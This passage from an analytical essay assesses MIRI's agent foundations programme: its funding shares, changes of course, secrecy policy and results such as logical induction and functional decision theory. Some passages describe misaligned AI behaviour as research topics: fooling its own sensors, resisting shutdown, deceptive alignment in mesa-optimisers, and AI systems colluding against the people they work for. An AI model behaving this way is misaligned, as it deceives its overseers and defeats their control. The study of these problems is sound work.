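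That mechanism was weak for agent foundations. A young researcher who moved from machine learning to logical uncertainty left a field with well-known conferences and prizes for one where few people could recognise a success. When credit does not attract people to an unpopular method, someone has to fund it deliberately, and an organisation like MIRI is one way to do that. But although a lack of credit explains why a good programme might be short of researchers, a bad programme would be short of them too.

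### Early work and late work

How much the field should have put into theory also depends on when that work is best done. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of work done early and late. He thought people were nearsighted about distant dangers, so someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

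Ord expected other kinds of work to be worth more if people did them early. These included finding out whether the field was heading in the right direction, improving skills and organisations, and attracting people and money. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Since surveys at the time put human-level AI decades away, he recommended concentrating on such activities for the next decade and leaving most specialist research until afterwards.

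MIRI's filters were a partial answer, because they left out problems that mainstream researchers would solve anyway. Ord also recognised that some work has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. This is the best argument for starting a deep theory early, but he was less certain of it than of anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, far short of the decades MIRI had in mind. He allowed for some early specialist research, mainly because it could show which problems mattered or win academic respect for the subject.

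Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave more weight to the chance that AI would arrive early. Only people working now can help if that happens, while many others will have time to work on a later arrival. He compared work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away, and assumed logarithmic returns. The relative value of an extra unit of work on the early case is then the product of three ratios:

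- how likely AI is to arrive early rather than late;
- how relevant present work is to the early case compared with the late one;
- how much total work the late case will receive compared with the early one.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the late case, even though the researchers thought AI was much more likely to come late. The product ranges from about 0.1 with the lowest estimate for each ratio to about 150 with the highest.

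Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work later, so that a 1 per cent increase now remains a 1 per cent increase for as long as the field grows. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable. He concluded that work aimed at a late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts further work, and that people should design it to do so.

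Agent foundations needed decades, so most of its value lay in the case where transformative AI arrived late. Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagreed about how much specialist research to do early, but both gave reasons to judge a long-term programme in 2014 more by the people and attention it brought in than by its theorems. Muehlhauser had hoped for that benefit. But Dewey thought HRAD attracted fewer new researchers than other safety work, which is a serious weakness by this standard. More recently, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most when people plan their work together as a portfolio.

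### Paying for research one doubts

Cotton-Barratt acted on this kind of reasoning at the end of 2016, when he gave to MIRI for the first time. He was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, would solve the problem, and he wanted the field to pursue several. Two or three years earlier, he had thought it more urgent to build an academic field connected with mainstream AI than to do MIRI's abstract work. By 2016 other people were building that field quickly. MIRI's share of the total was shrinking, so he thought each addition to MIRI's work was worth relatively more.

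The newer machine-learning groups had money but struggled to find researchers, whereas MIRI had candidates but had just missed its fundraising target. Cotton-Barratt guessed that, because of this difference, MIRI compared with other technical safety work 5 to 20 times more favourably as a use of money than as a use of labour.

If a researcher would do only a fifth as much good at MIRI as at a machine-learning group, a factor of 5 means a dollar does equal good in either place, and a factor of 20 means it does four times as much good at MIRI. Someone could therefore sensibly advise a student to study machine learning and also donate to MIRI. Cotton-Barratt did not mean that MIRI was 5 to 20 times as good as the alternatives. He was pretty uncertain about the figure and called the consideration significant but not overwhelming.

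A donation to MIRI could worsen the staff shortage at other groups, because MIRI would spend the money on hiring people who might otherwise have joined them. Cotton-Barratt raised this objection himself and answered that MIRI's researchers often had different backgrounds from those the other groups needed. This was plausible for logicians, but less so for anyone who could easily have moved into machine learning.

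In the discussion that followed, a reader worried that the field might keep its current shape permanently. Cotton-Barratt thought this unlikely. He wasn't sure that MIRI's approach had too small a share of the field in 2016, but he expected machine-learning approaches to take a very large share later and wanted to push back a little in advance. Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, also donated to MIRI that year for similar reasons.

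Anna Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board, offered a more general defence in the same discussion. She said research begins as one person's vague idea and becomes an intuition that a few close colleagues share. Later, many people in the field find it interesting but disagree about its value, and finally everyone recognises it as a clear result. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that young fields go through a period without an agreed paradigm, and Salamon read him as saying that no work reaches the last stage during that period. She thought AI safety was still in it, so even good research could be expected to go years without recognised results.

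Salamon concluded that such a field does best when researchers with varied training have secure funding and choose their own problems. Funders understand the details less well than the people doing the work, and pressure to look useful may drive researchers away from the ideas most likely to matter. Secure funding might make the typical researcher less productive, but she accepted this because she expected most of the value to come from a few exceptional successes. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed, but he thought MIRI should work much harder at explaining its foundations, since people often discover that an idea doesn't work when they try to write it down clearly. Salamon replied that researchers should explain their work as well as they can but be free to choose problems that are hard to explain.

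Her argument supports variety and is a good reason not to end a young programme over a few lukewarm reviews. It doesn't support agent foundations in particular, because it applies equally to any other unproven idea.

### How much did theory get?

The shares for 2015 to 2017 are MIRI's total spending divided by Farquhar's totals, so they are upper limits if we ignore scattered work elsewhere.

| Year | What the count covers | Whole count | MIRI or agent foundations | Share |
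|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Spending on AI safety | $1.75 million | About half | About 50% |
| 2015 | Spending on AI safety | $3.28 million | $1.65 million | 50% |
| 2016 | Spending on AI safety | $6.56 million | $1.73 million | 26% |
| 2017 | Spending on AI safety (total is a forecast) | $10.5 million | $2.1 million | 20% |
| 2025 | Full-time technical researchers | 620 | 8 | 1% |

Farquhar's totals include strategy and outreach but leave out mainstream research that might also make AI safer, such as program verification. His figures for industry are rough, and he warned that high salaries at AI companies exaggerate the growth in work. MIRI's share of the people also differs from its share of the money. Its seven research fellows made up more than half of the technical safety researchers he counted at MIRI and the three company laboratories at the end of 2016, though this leaves out academics.

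The 2025 figure comes from a headcount of about 70 technical organisations, based on their websites and a good deal of guesswork. It probably misses many university researchers and Chinese groups. It classes only three active organisations as working on agent foundations and lists MIRI's technical programme as having ended in 2024. Adding the four people at a separate theoretical group brings the share to 2 per cent.

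The break-even model can supply illustrative weights for comparing these shares with the allocation rule. At the midpoints used earlier, theory was worth 0.0198 in 2014 and 0.0142 in 2017, and experiments were worth 0.0148 in both years. If experiments were the only alternative, theory should have received 57 per cent of the budget in 2014 and 49 per cent in 2017. If there were five alternatives, each as good as experiments, theory should have received 21 per cent and 16 per cent. The number of good alternatives matters far more here than the change in beliefs about AI between those years.

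In 2014 the field had few alternatives with people ready to work on them, but by 2017 it had several. Theory's share of the money, half in 2014 and a fifth in 2017, was close in both years to what the rule gives for someone with these middling beliefs. A sceptic would think the 2017 share too high. With Dewey's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that mature HRAD would help, and the same five alternatives, it should have been about 9 per cent, less than half the actual share. Dewey still thought MIRI was about the right size.

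The present share is harder to defend using the 2017 weights, but those weights are out of date. Advanced AI now seems closer and deep learning still dominates, so a funder might cut theory's weight to a quarter of its 2017 value. If the funder also counts ten good alternatives instead of five, the rule gives theory about 2 per cent, or 14 or 15 of the 620 researchers. The actual figure is lower, though the uncertainty in both numbers is larger than the gap between them.

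The number of people working on agent foundations has hardly changed, from MIRI's seven research fellows in 2016 to eight researchers in the 2025 count, while the rest of the field has grown enormously. Cotton-Barratt was right to expect most of the new resources to go to machine learning. The eight researchers work in groups of five, two and one, so a funder who wanted to support theory would have to consider whether any group is large enough to make progress.

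## Did MIRI hedge its bet and change course in time?

Agent foundations could pay off only if researchers had decades to develop it and AI designers could apply it to their systems. A hedge would have been work that paid off if AI arrived early or was built with deep learning. MIRI changed course in 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2024. The 2016 change was a hedge, but the researchers working on it had stopped by the end of 2017.

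### The 2016 machine-learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda, on what would follow if techniques like present-day machine learning produced general AI. The original agenda made no assumption about whether advanced AI would resemble existing systems. But recent progress in deep learning had suggested to MIRI's staff that fairly simple neural-network methods could be very powerful and general. Jessica Taylor led the work. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of MIRI's team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. By August, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey were also contributing, and MIRI (2016) expected the agenda to take about half of its research effort.

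*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight problems. A program might learn to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank is under clouds and every scene without a tank is sunny. When it sees a tank in sunshine, it should notice that its training does not settle the answer and ask a person. A program that writes stories should also report whatever helps a person judge them, such as whether it copied from another story. After studying 100 burritos, a program should make more ordinary burritos and avoid tiny ones that are cheaper to make and technically count. A program asked for a strawberry in the room should supply one instead of fooling its own sensors, and a program asked for a house should not pull down the neighbours' houses for materials. The other three problems were how to imitate people safely, how to stop a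 system from trying too hard, and how to remove its incentive to gain resources or prevent its own shutdown.

Some of these problems also appear in the older agenda, but Taylor's group had a different kind of machine in mind, a limited system that carries out specific tasks. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained that the first three problems concern systems that act on their users' short-term wishes. In an online question session, MIRI's staff said the new agenda's questions would be more interesting if variants of deep learning turned out to be enough. Agent foundations was least likely to apply in that case, so the new agenda was a hedge as well as a response to evidence. MIRI also hoped it would make collaboration with machine-learning researchers easier.

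Larks, an early critic who reviews AI safety charities for donors, wrote in *2017 AI risk literature review and charity* that the move was possibly a mistake, because mainstream machine-learning researchers could do this work much more easily than they could do agent foundations, and because it was somewhat outside MIRI's expertise. Larks admitted that mainstream researchers had generally not done it. They were beginning to, though, as researchers at Google and OpenAI had published their own list of safety problems that summer. Larks's argument is good on where MIRI added most to the field but weaker on what MIRI should have chosen as a fallback, because the work most likely to succeed when a team's speciality proves useless will usually be outside that speciality.

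The researchers working on the agenda soon left it. By March 2017 Critch had begun two years at a new research centre in Berkeley, according to MIRI (2017), and the others also moved on to other projects, on good terms. MIRI's staff wrote in *2017 in review* (2018) that they still considered the problems highly important but had found them less obviously tractable than their other research.

In spring 2017 MIRI came to think it more likely that AI would arrive early and resemble existing machine learning. The 2016 agenda was meant for that case, yet MIRI reduced its work on that agenda the same year. It is legitimate to stop working on a problem because it is too hard, but a year or so of work by about five people is weak evidence that it is. MIRI hired at least five research staff in 2017, so it could probably have rebuilt the programme if its leaders had wanted to.

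### What MIRI's predictions measured

MIRI's own forecasts gave it some evidence about tractability. Soares predicted how much progress the staff would make in each research area and later scored the result, with 1 for limited progress, 3 for modest and 5 for sizable. Scott Garrabrant, who took over the predictions in 2018, helped score the 2017 results. The table lists each prediction followed by its score, as in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

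| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance (keeping a flawed system correctable) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification (choosing its goals) | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

MIRI's review of 2017 gives the 2016 prediction for world-models as 3, but this looks like a mistake, because Soares wrote in August 2016 that he expected sizable progress there.

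Eight of the 15 predictions were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high, so Soares was not generally too optimistic. He was not especially accurate either. His predictions for 2016 and 2017 missed by a total of 10 points, while repeating the previous year's scores would have missed by 7. The sample is tiny and the points are only labels, so the comparison shows little more than that progress was hard to foresee. The earliest predictions are also weaker evidence than the later ones, because Soares published his expectations for 2015 after the year had ended and those for 2016 in August of that year.

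MIRI was candid about some of the failures. In 2018 Garrabrant combined most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into one category, with a prediction of 3 and a score of 4 for 2016. MIRI pointed out that this made the forecasts look better than they were, because Soares had expected little from Vingean reflection and much more from the other two areas, and the opposite had happened.

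MIRI classed most of its machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. Soares predicted modest progress in both for 2016, but error tolerance scored only 1 and value specification 2. By the following March he expected only limited progress in either. These scores help explain why MIRI let the agenda lapse. The scores gave MIRI no similar reason to doubt agent foundations, whose main topics usually matched or beat the predictions.

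But the people who scored the work had directed it or done it, and they were rating the importance of the year's largest result within each area. Research on logical uncertainty could have scored 5 every year even if none of it applied to the AI systems companies were building. None of the recorded predictions was about whether the work would apply to such systems. Soares could have predicted, for instance, that by 2019 someone outside MIRI would use one of its results to find or explain a fault in a trained network.

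Nate Soares would probably have considered that an unfair test. Soares (2018) wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to, because its value lay in making people less confused. He admitted that, for the time being, people had to judge such progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. Yet someone who has become less confused about reasoning machines should eventually be able to predict something about real ones that other people cannot. MIRI could have written down such a prediction, even with a ten-year deadline.

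In a 2025 discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that staff were pretty well calibrated when they estimated a project's chance of working out. The published scores cannot confirm this, because they are not probabilities.

### The 2017 directions and the turn to secrecy

The new directions of 2017 came from ideas that Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had developed separately. They included the search for a replacement for gradient descent, attempts to make parts of a machine's thinking transparent, and experiments on alignment problems that nobody had yet tested in software. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and used that code to test their intuitions.

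Soares presented this work partly as a hedge. MIRI had told donors that with enough money it would try alternative lines of attack, and he thought the new directions were in that spirit. But he also wrote that anyone who was not excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory probably would not be excited by the new work. Both programmes depended on MIRI's belief, stated in an earlier fundraising appeal, that advanced AI would be very hard to align without methods more principled than the machine learning of the time. Both would have trouble if deep learning produced advanced AI first.

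The new research directions were only partly a response to evidence. Fallenstein had begun the earliest version around 2015, before MIRI revised its timelines. The revision added urgency, but MIRI also had more money, and the work could use good engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians that agent foundations required. MIRI's leaders may have reasoned that if deep learning was advancing and could not be made safe, somebody had to replace it quickly. That reasoning is consistent, but Soares said that MIRI was not trying to beat modern machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. Companies might therefore have had to accept a less convenient method for the sake of safety, and if advanced AI arrived early, there would be little time to persuade them.

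MIRI kept this work private. In 2017 it planned to do so until at least late that year, and to reconsider in the autumn how much effort to put into the work. In 2018 it adopted a general policy of keeping most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares's main worry was that a theory of safe optimisation might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory, and MIRI could not tell beforehand which its own results would resemble. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower limits to keep rounding errors within known bounds. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and results like that would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely in closed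 meetings, and Soares did not think outsiders gained much from half-finished ideas.

He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get scientific feedback, help others with its discoveries and raise money, and maintaining secrecy would take extra work. He still thought the policy would speed up the research overall.

Soares recognised that the danger of helping AI developers was smaller if timelines were short, because the theory would have little time to influence them. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, so he did not want a publication policy that was safe only if AI came soon. This was prudent for limiting harm, but secrecy offered the most protection if AI was far off, which is also when outside criticism would have had the most time to improve the work.

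The policy also left a gap in MIRI's predictions. The scores excluded research that staff did not expect to publish soon, so MIRI's largest programme had no public score from 2017 on.

### What "largely failed" meant in 2020

In December 2019 MIRI described its progress on the new directions as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant the attempt to replace gradient descent, though people sometimes repeat the quote as an admission that agent foundations had failed.

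The same update shows that work on agent foundations was continuing. It lists two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year: Garrabrant's account of how to divide a situation into an agent and its environment, and a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. According to MIRI (2024), the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

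Soares used "failure" to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought AI might arrive. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new experiments.

This was a response to evidence, and it counts in favour of MIRI's process. Within four years, Soares and Yudkowsky gave up a project that had grown out of their own ideas, and they said so publicly. But they remained just as pessimistic about everyone else's approaches and expected MIRI's next plan to look quite different from the popular ones. They considered housing a more varied collection of projects at MIRI, which already had some variety. That year its researcher Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals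 for making advanced AI safe, most of them based on existing machine-learning methods.

### The 2024 change of mission

MIRI began to concentrate on policy and public communication in 2023 and explained the change in early 2024. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people until researchers understood much better how to make such systems safe. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate of the time until general AI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Policymakers and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI still thought policy would very probably fail, but considered every other plan that it knew of even less likely to succeed.

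The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or turning it into an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure, but decided it was better to part.

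Waiting seven years after MIRI first shortened its timelines was not unreasonable for a small team that cost little compared with MIRI's other work. The delay in turning to policy is harder to judge. MIRI might have had much less success before the release of ChatGPT, when few politicians were interested. But a halt is most valuable if safety research is too slow, so working towards one would have been a natural hedge from the beginning. MIRI did so only after its leaders had lost hope in the research, and by then it had given away some useful assets. One reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wondered how much influence MIRI might have had if it had kept the Singularity Summit.

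Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the change. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought its greater advantage in the longer term was research. She wanted more experimental staff, and thought MIRI's experience with agent foundations could help produce a theoretical basis for safety standards. MIRI moved partly in this direction. In April 2024, Harlan Stewart, who writes its newsletter, announced that Thiergart and Peter Barnett were starting a team to work on the technical side of AI regulation.

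Another reader of the June newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI would drop research that people could do during the halt. A MIRI employee replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the work existed. The reader had a point, because agent foundations fits well with MIRI's new policy work. If governments stop AI development for decades, theorists will have the time they need. But the theory is not a hedge against the policy failing, since both probably fail if companies keep building AI. MIRI could therefore reasonably leave the theory to others, provided somebody else paid for it.

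At first, hardly anyone funded the researchers who had left MIRI's agent foundations team. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 discussing the team's future and, later, applying for grants and jobs. Several former members applied for money through a new network called AFFINE, but it received fairly little. Some of them later joined an organisation called Resolution. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would work there with Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, in the spirit of the old MIRI team. Four of the five had worked at MIRI.

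### Lessons about hedging

The 2016 agenda and the 2017 directions differ most in the conditions under which they would have succeeded. Suppose agent foundations can succeed only if researchers find principled new foundations for AI in time and developers use them. If there is a 20 per cent chance of that, and agent foundations would then have a 50 per cent chance of success, its overall chance is 10 per cent. A second programme may also have a 10 per cent chance, but how much it adds depends on its assumptions.

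| When the second programme can succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the same premise is true | 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 | 5 points |
| Independently of the first | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 | 9 points |
| Only if the premise is false | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 10 points |

With these invented figures, a programme that shares the main bet's premise has to be about twice as promising to add as much as one that pays off when the premise is false. The 2017 directions resembled the first row, and the 2016 agenda resembled the last. So MIRI could have been right that the 2016 agenda was less tractable and still have gained more by continuing it.

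Secrecy made the 2017 research directions harder to correct. MIRI's published work had received blunt criticism in 2016, some of it useful, but few outsiders could judge whether its unpublished replacement for gradient descent was promising. When the project ended, Soares could not tell whether the theory or the execution was at fault, and other researchers could learn little from the failure. MIRI had good reasons not to publish everything, but it had shown logical induction to two outside reviewers in confidence before publishing it. Private review of that kind allows some outside criticism without sharing the work with AI developers.

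MIRI also set a date for reviewing the 2017 directions, but it didn't publicly say which results would lead it to stop. The programme grew after the autumn review. In late 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to "die soon", and two years later he gave it up. MIRI could have said, for example, that it would stop unless, by the end of 2019, its staff had a program that learned some simple task without gradient descent and whose workings they could explain. If it had missed that target, it might still have been sensible to continue, but MIRI would have had to say why.

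By 2020, stopping had become harder. MIRI had been recruiting software engineers since the spring of 2017 and had grown largely around the new directions. When the leaders changed their minds, some employees left because they were especially suited to the work that was ending. Agent foundations had the same problem, since MIRI had hired its mathematicians for a very close match in research taste. An organisation that hires for one approach loses staff and experience whenever it changes direction, so it has a reason to continue too long. It can reduce that loss by hiring at least some people who could do either kind of work.

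### The case for focus

A defender of MIRI could argue that a small group shouldn't try to hedge at all. In 2016, the three people on a second agenda were already half of MIRI's team. Soares argued that some confusions can be cleared up only after others, so the work must be done in sequence, and that small communities have often made this kind of progress. He gave the example of Michael Faraday, whose long notebooks on electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. By 2018, it seemed to Soares that most other people motivated by AI safety were trying to influence or build up the field, and he thought MIRI would do more good by working directly on the central problems.

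A small group can also leave hedging to others, though this was a much better defence in 2017 than in 2014, when there were almost no others. Larks's review supports this defence, since it found that hardly anyone outside MIRI would have produced MIRI's kind of mathematics. But the growing number of organisations did not guarantee a variety of ideas. In December 2016 a blogger who gave a modest sum to MIRI was unsure how much diversity the new AI safety groups had brought (Bayesian Investor Blog 2016). A reader of MIRI's 2024 mission update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original lines of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions.

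Donors can use this defence more easily than MIRI's leaders can. Soares and Yudkowsky thought most other alignment research was unlikely to work, so by their own beliefs it was a poor hedge. If they were right, the best hedge was to slow AI down, and MIRI had reduced its outreach in 2013 because groups at Oxford and Cambridge were better placed to do that work.

The benefits of focus can excuse MIRI for not running a second programme, but they don't explain why it published no stopping conditions or forecasts of applicability. Writing those down would have taken a few days of staff time without drawing anyone away from the main work.

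## What did the research produce, and does its result count against the decision?

For 2015 and 2016, MIRI scored its work on logical uncertainty higher than any other part of the agenda. That work produced logical induction, the result that later led Open Philanthropy to make its larger grant.

### The main results

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Each day a slow process proves a few more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out each day's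 trades in polynomial time, meaning no longer than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

Suppose the reasoner will always pay 30 cents for a share that pays out $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells the reasoner one share for each digit takes in 30 cents and pays out 10 cents per share on average. After a thousand digits the trader is about $200 ahead, and the profit keeps growing. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these shares at about 10 cents, even for digits it has no time to calculate. It must also learn to keep its beliefs roughly consistent. If it pays 70 cents a share for each of two claims that can't both be true, a trader can sell it both for $1.40 and pay out at most $1.

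Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it merges more traders into a single one and looks for prices at which that trader would choose not to trade. Such prices exist for any single trader. They proved that any logical inductor has formal versions of ten properties that earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner. For example, it learns what its own beliefs are without falling into paradox, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. But they called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it doesn't choose what to think about, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long they take to hold.

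*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a rule for cases like the agenda's example of a program that plays against its own copy. Under this rule, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would lead to the best result, given that other people or machines may be computing the same function or predicting its output.

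They compared this rule with its rivals on two old puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time offers two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An agent who takes only the second box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while one who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, because the second box is already full or empty and the choice can't change that.

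In the other puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It does well on Newcomb's problem, but here it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be bad news about one's health. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this one, which does best in both. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning, so her prediction depends on what the agent concludes, whereas the lesion has no such model and does not depend on that conclusion.

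The standard objection is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can always invent a puzzle that rewards a bad theory, such as choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet. They answer that this predictor responds only to what the agent chooses, however the agent reaches the choice. This is a serious contribution to a philosophical debate, but using their decision rule in a program would still require a general account of what would follow if a function had a different output from its actual one, which was the difficulty the 2014 agenda began with.

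*Embedded Agency* (2018), an illustrated series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, reorganised the agenda around the difference between an agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, and an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The game can't damage the player, but an embedded agent is much smaller than its world and is made of parts that can break or change. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the resulting problems into decision theory, world-models, trust between an agent and its successors, and keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. The series made the agenda much easier to understand, which critics had been asking for since 2016, but it didn't solve any of the four problems.

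The output with the most bearing on deep learning addresses a problem close to the last of those. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its goal need not be the one its trainers rewarded. Suppose engineers train a program to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The program may learn to look for doors or for red things, and both work equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find its way to the furniture.

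Hubinger and colleagues used "inner alignment" for the problem of making a network's own goal match the training goal, and "outer alignment" for the problem of choosing the right training goal. They also described deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the training goal and pursues it only as a means to some other end. They admitted that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers were "very poorly understood".

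### Uses and side effects

Several later theorists have built on MIRI's mathematics. One line of work starts from AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power that Dewey mentioned in his criticism of HRAD. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could in principle simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI, so it cannot model another agent like itself. In 2015 MIRI's researchers got around this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, each output has a probability of one half and there is no contradiction.

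*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits MIRI with using this idea to build a version of AIXI that belongs to the same class as the environments it reasons about. The most serious limitation is that the agent still needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a machine that improves itself, which the work on Vingean reflection was meant to explain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related oracle for agents that learn alongside one another, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites four papers that MIRI's researchers wrote or co-wrote in 2015 and 2016.

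Later research has also returned to logical induction. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) compares it with heuristic estimators, which estimate a mathematical quantity from an incomplete argument. A logical inductor gives more weight to forecasting algorithms that have done well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator works from arguments about the quantity itself. The newer programme therefore takes a different approach to MIRI's question.

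*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents logical induction alongside FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot do cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. AI systems that can read one another's code might use the same kind of reasoning to collude against the people they work for. According to the invitation, nearly all of this subject is unexplored.

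This later work is good evidence that the concepts can lead to further research. But it is also theory, so it doesn't meet the standard Dewey set in 2017, when he looked for a case of someone using a description of ideal reasoning to fix or prevent a fault in a real AI system.

The agenda's side effects have probably reached more people than its theorems. Researchers who study trained networks now routinely use the terms "inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment," which come from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. MIRI funded the paper and Garrabrant co-wrote it, but it relies on the agenda's way of thinking about agents and uses hardly any of its mathematics. Its acknowledgments include people outside MIRI who gave comments, among them Paul Christiano, one of HRAD's main critics. MIRI deserves some credit for the ideas, but a group that had studied agents without working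 on provability logic might have reached them too.

MIRI wrote in 2024 that from 2013 it had also focused on helping the alignment field outside MIRI get started. If so, gaining recruits and vocabulary for the field was part of the aim, and Ord and Cotton-Barratt had argued at the time that early work should be judged largely by such effects. The plan MIRI published in April 2013 only partly supports this account. MIRI hoped to interest mathematicians through workshops, but it also cut public outreach.

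### Four explanations for the failure

MIRI's own explanation is that there was too little time. After its leaders had put their own research aside, a staff member said the projects were still producing results, but too slowly to make much difference to whether humanity survives. This risk was foreseeable from the start. In 2014 a careful person already had to allow for human-level AI within about twenty years, and by 2017 MIRI itself thought an early arrival was more likely than it had before. However, MIRI parted with the team in 2024 because it expected time to run out, which had not yet happened. If progress in AI stalls, or governments halt it as MIRI now hopes, there may have been plenty of time after all.

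Another possibility is that the problems were intractable. The record on this is mixed. When Garrabrant and colleagues began, it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty, and writers had been listing desirable properties since at least 1950. Two years after the agenda appeared, Garrabrant and colleagues derived ten of these properties from a single criterion, which was much faster progress than a sceptic would have predicted. But nobody has turned the result into a method that a machine with limited resources could use. Decision theory advanced steadily without reaching its central goal, and MIRI's scores for correctable systems and the choice of goals were poor. No one could have known in 2014 how tractable the problems were, and trying to solve them was a sensible way to find out. In 2017 the evidence on tractability was, if anything, encouraging, so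 it is hard to fault MIRI on this ground for continuing.

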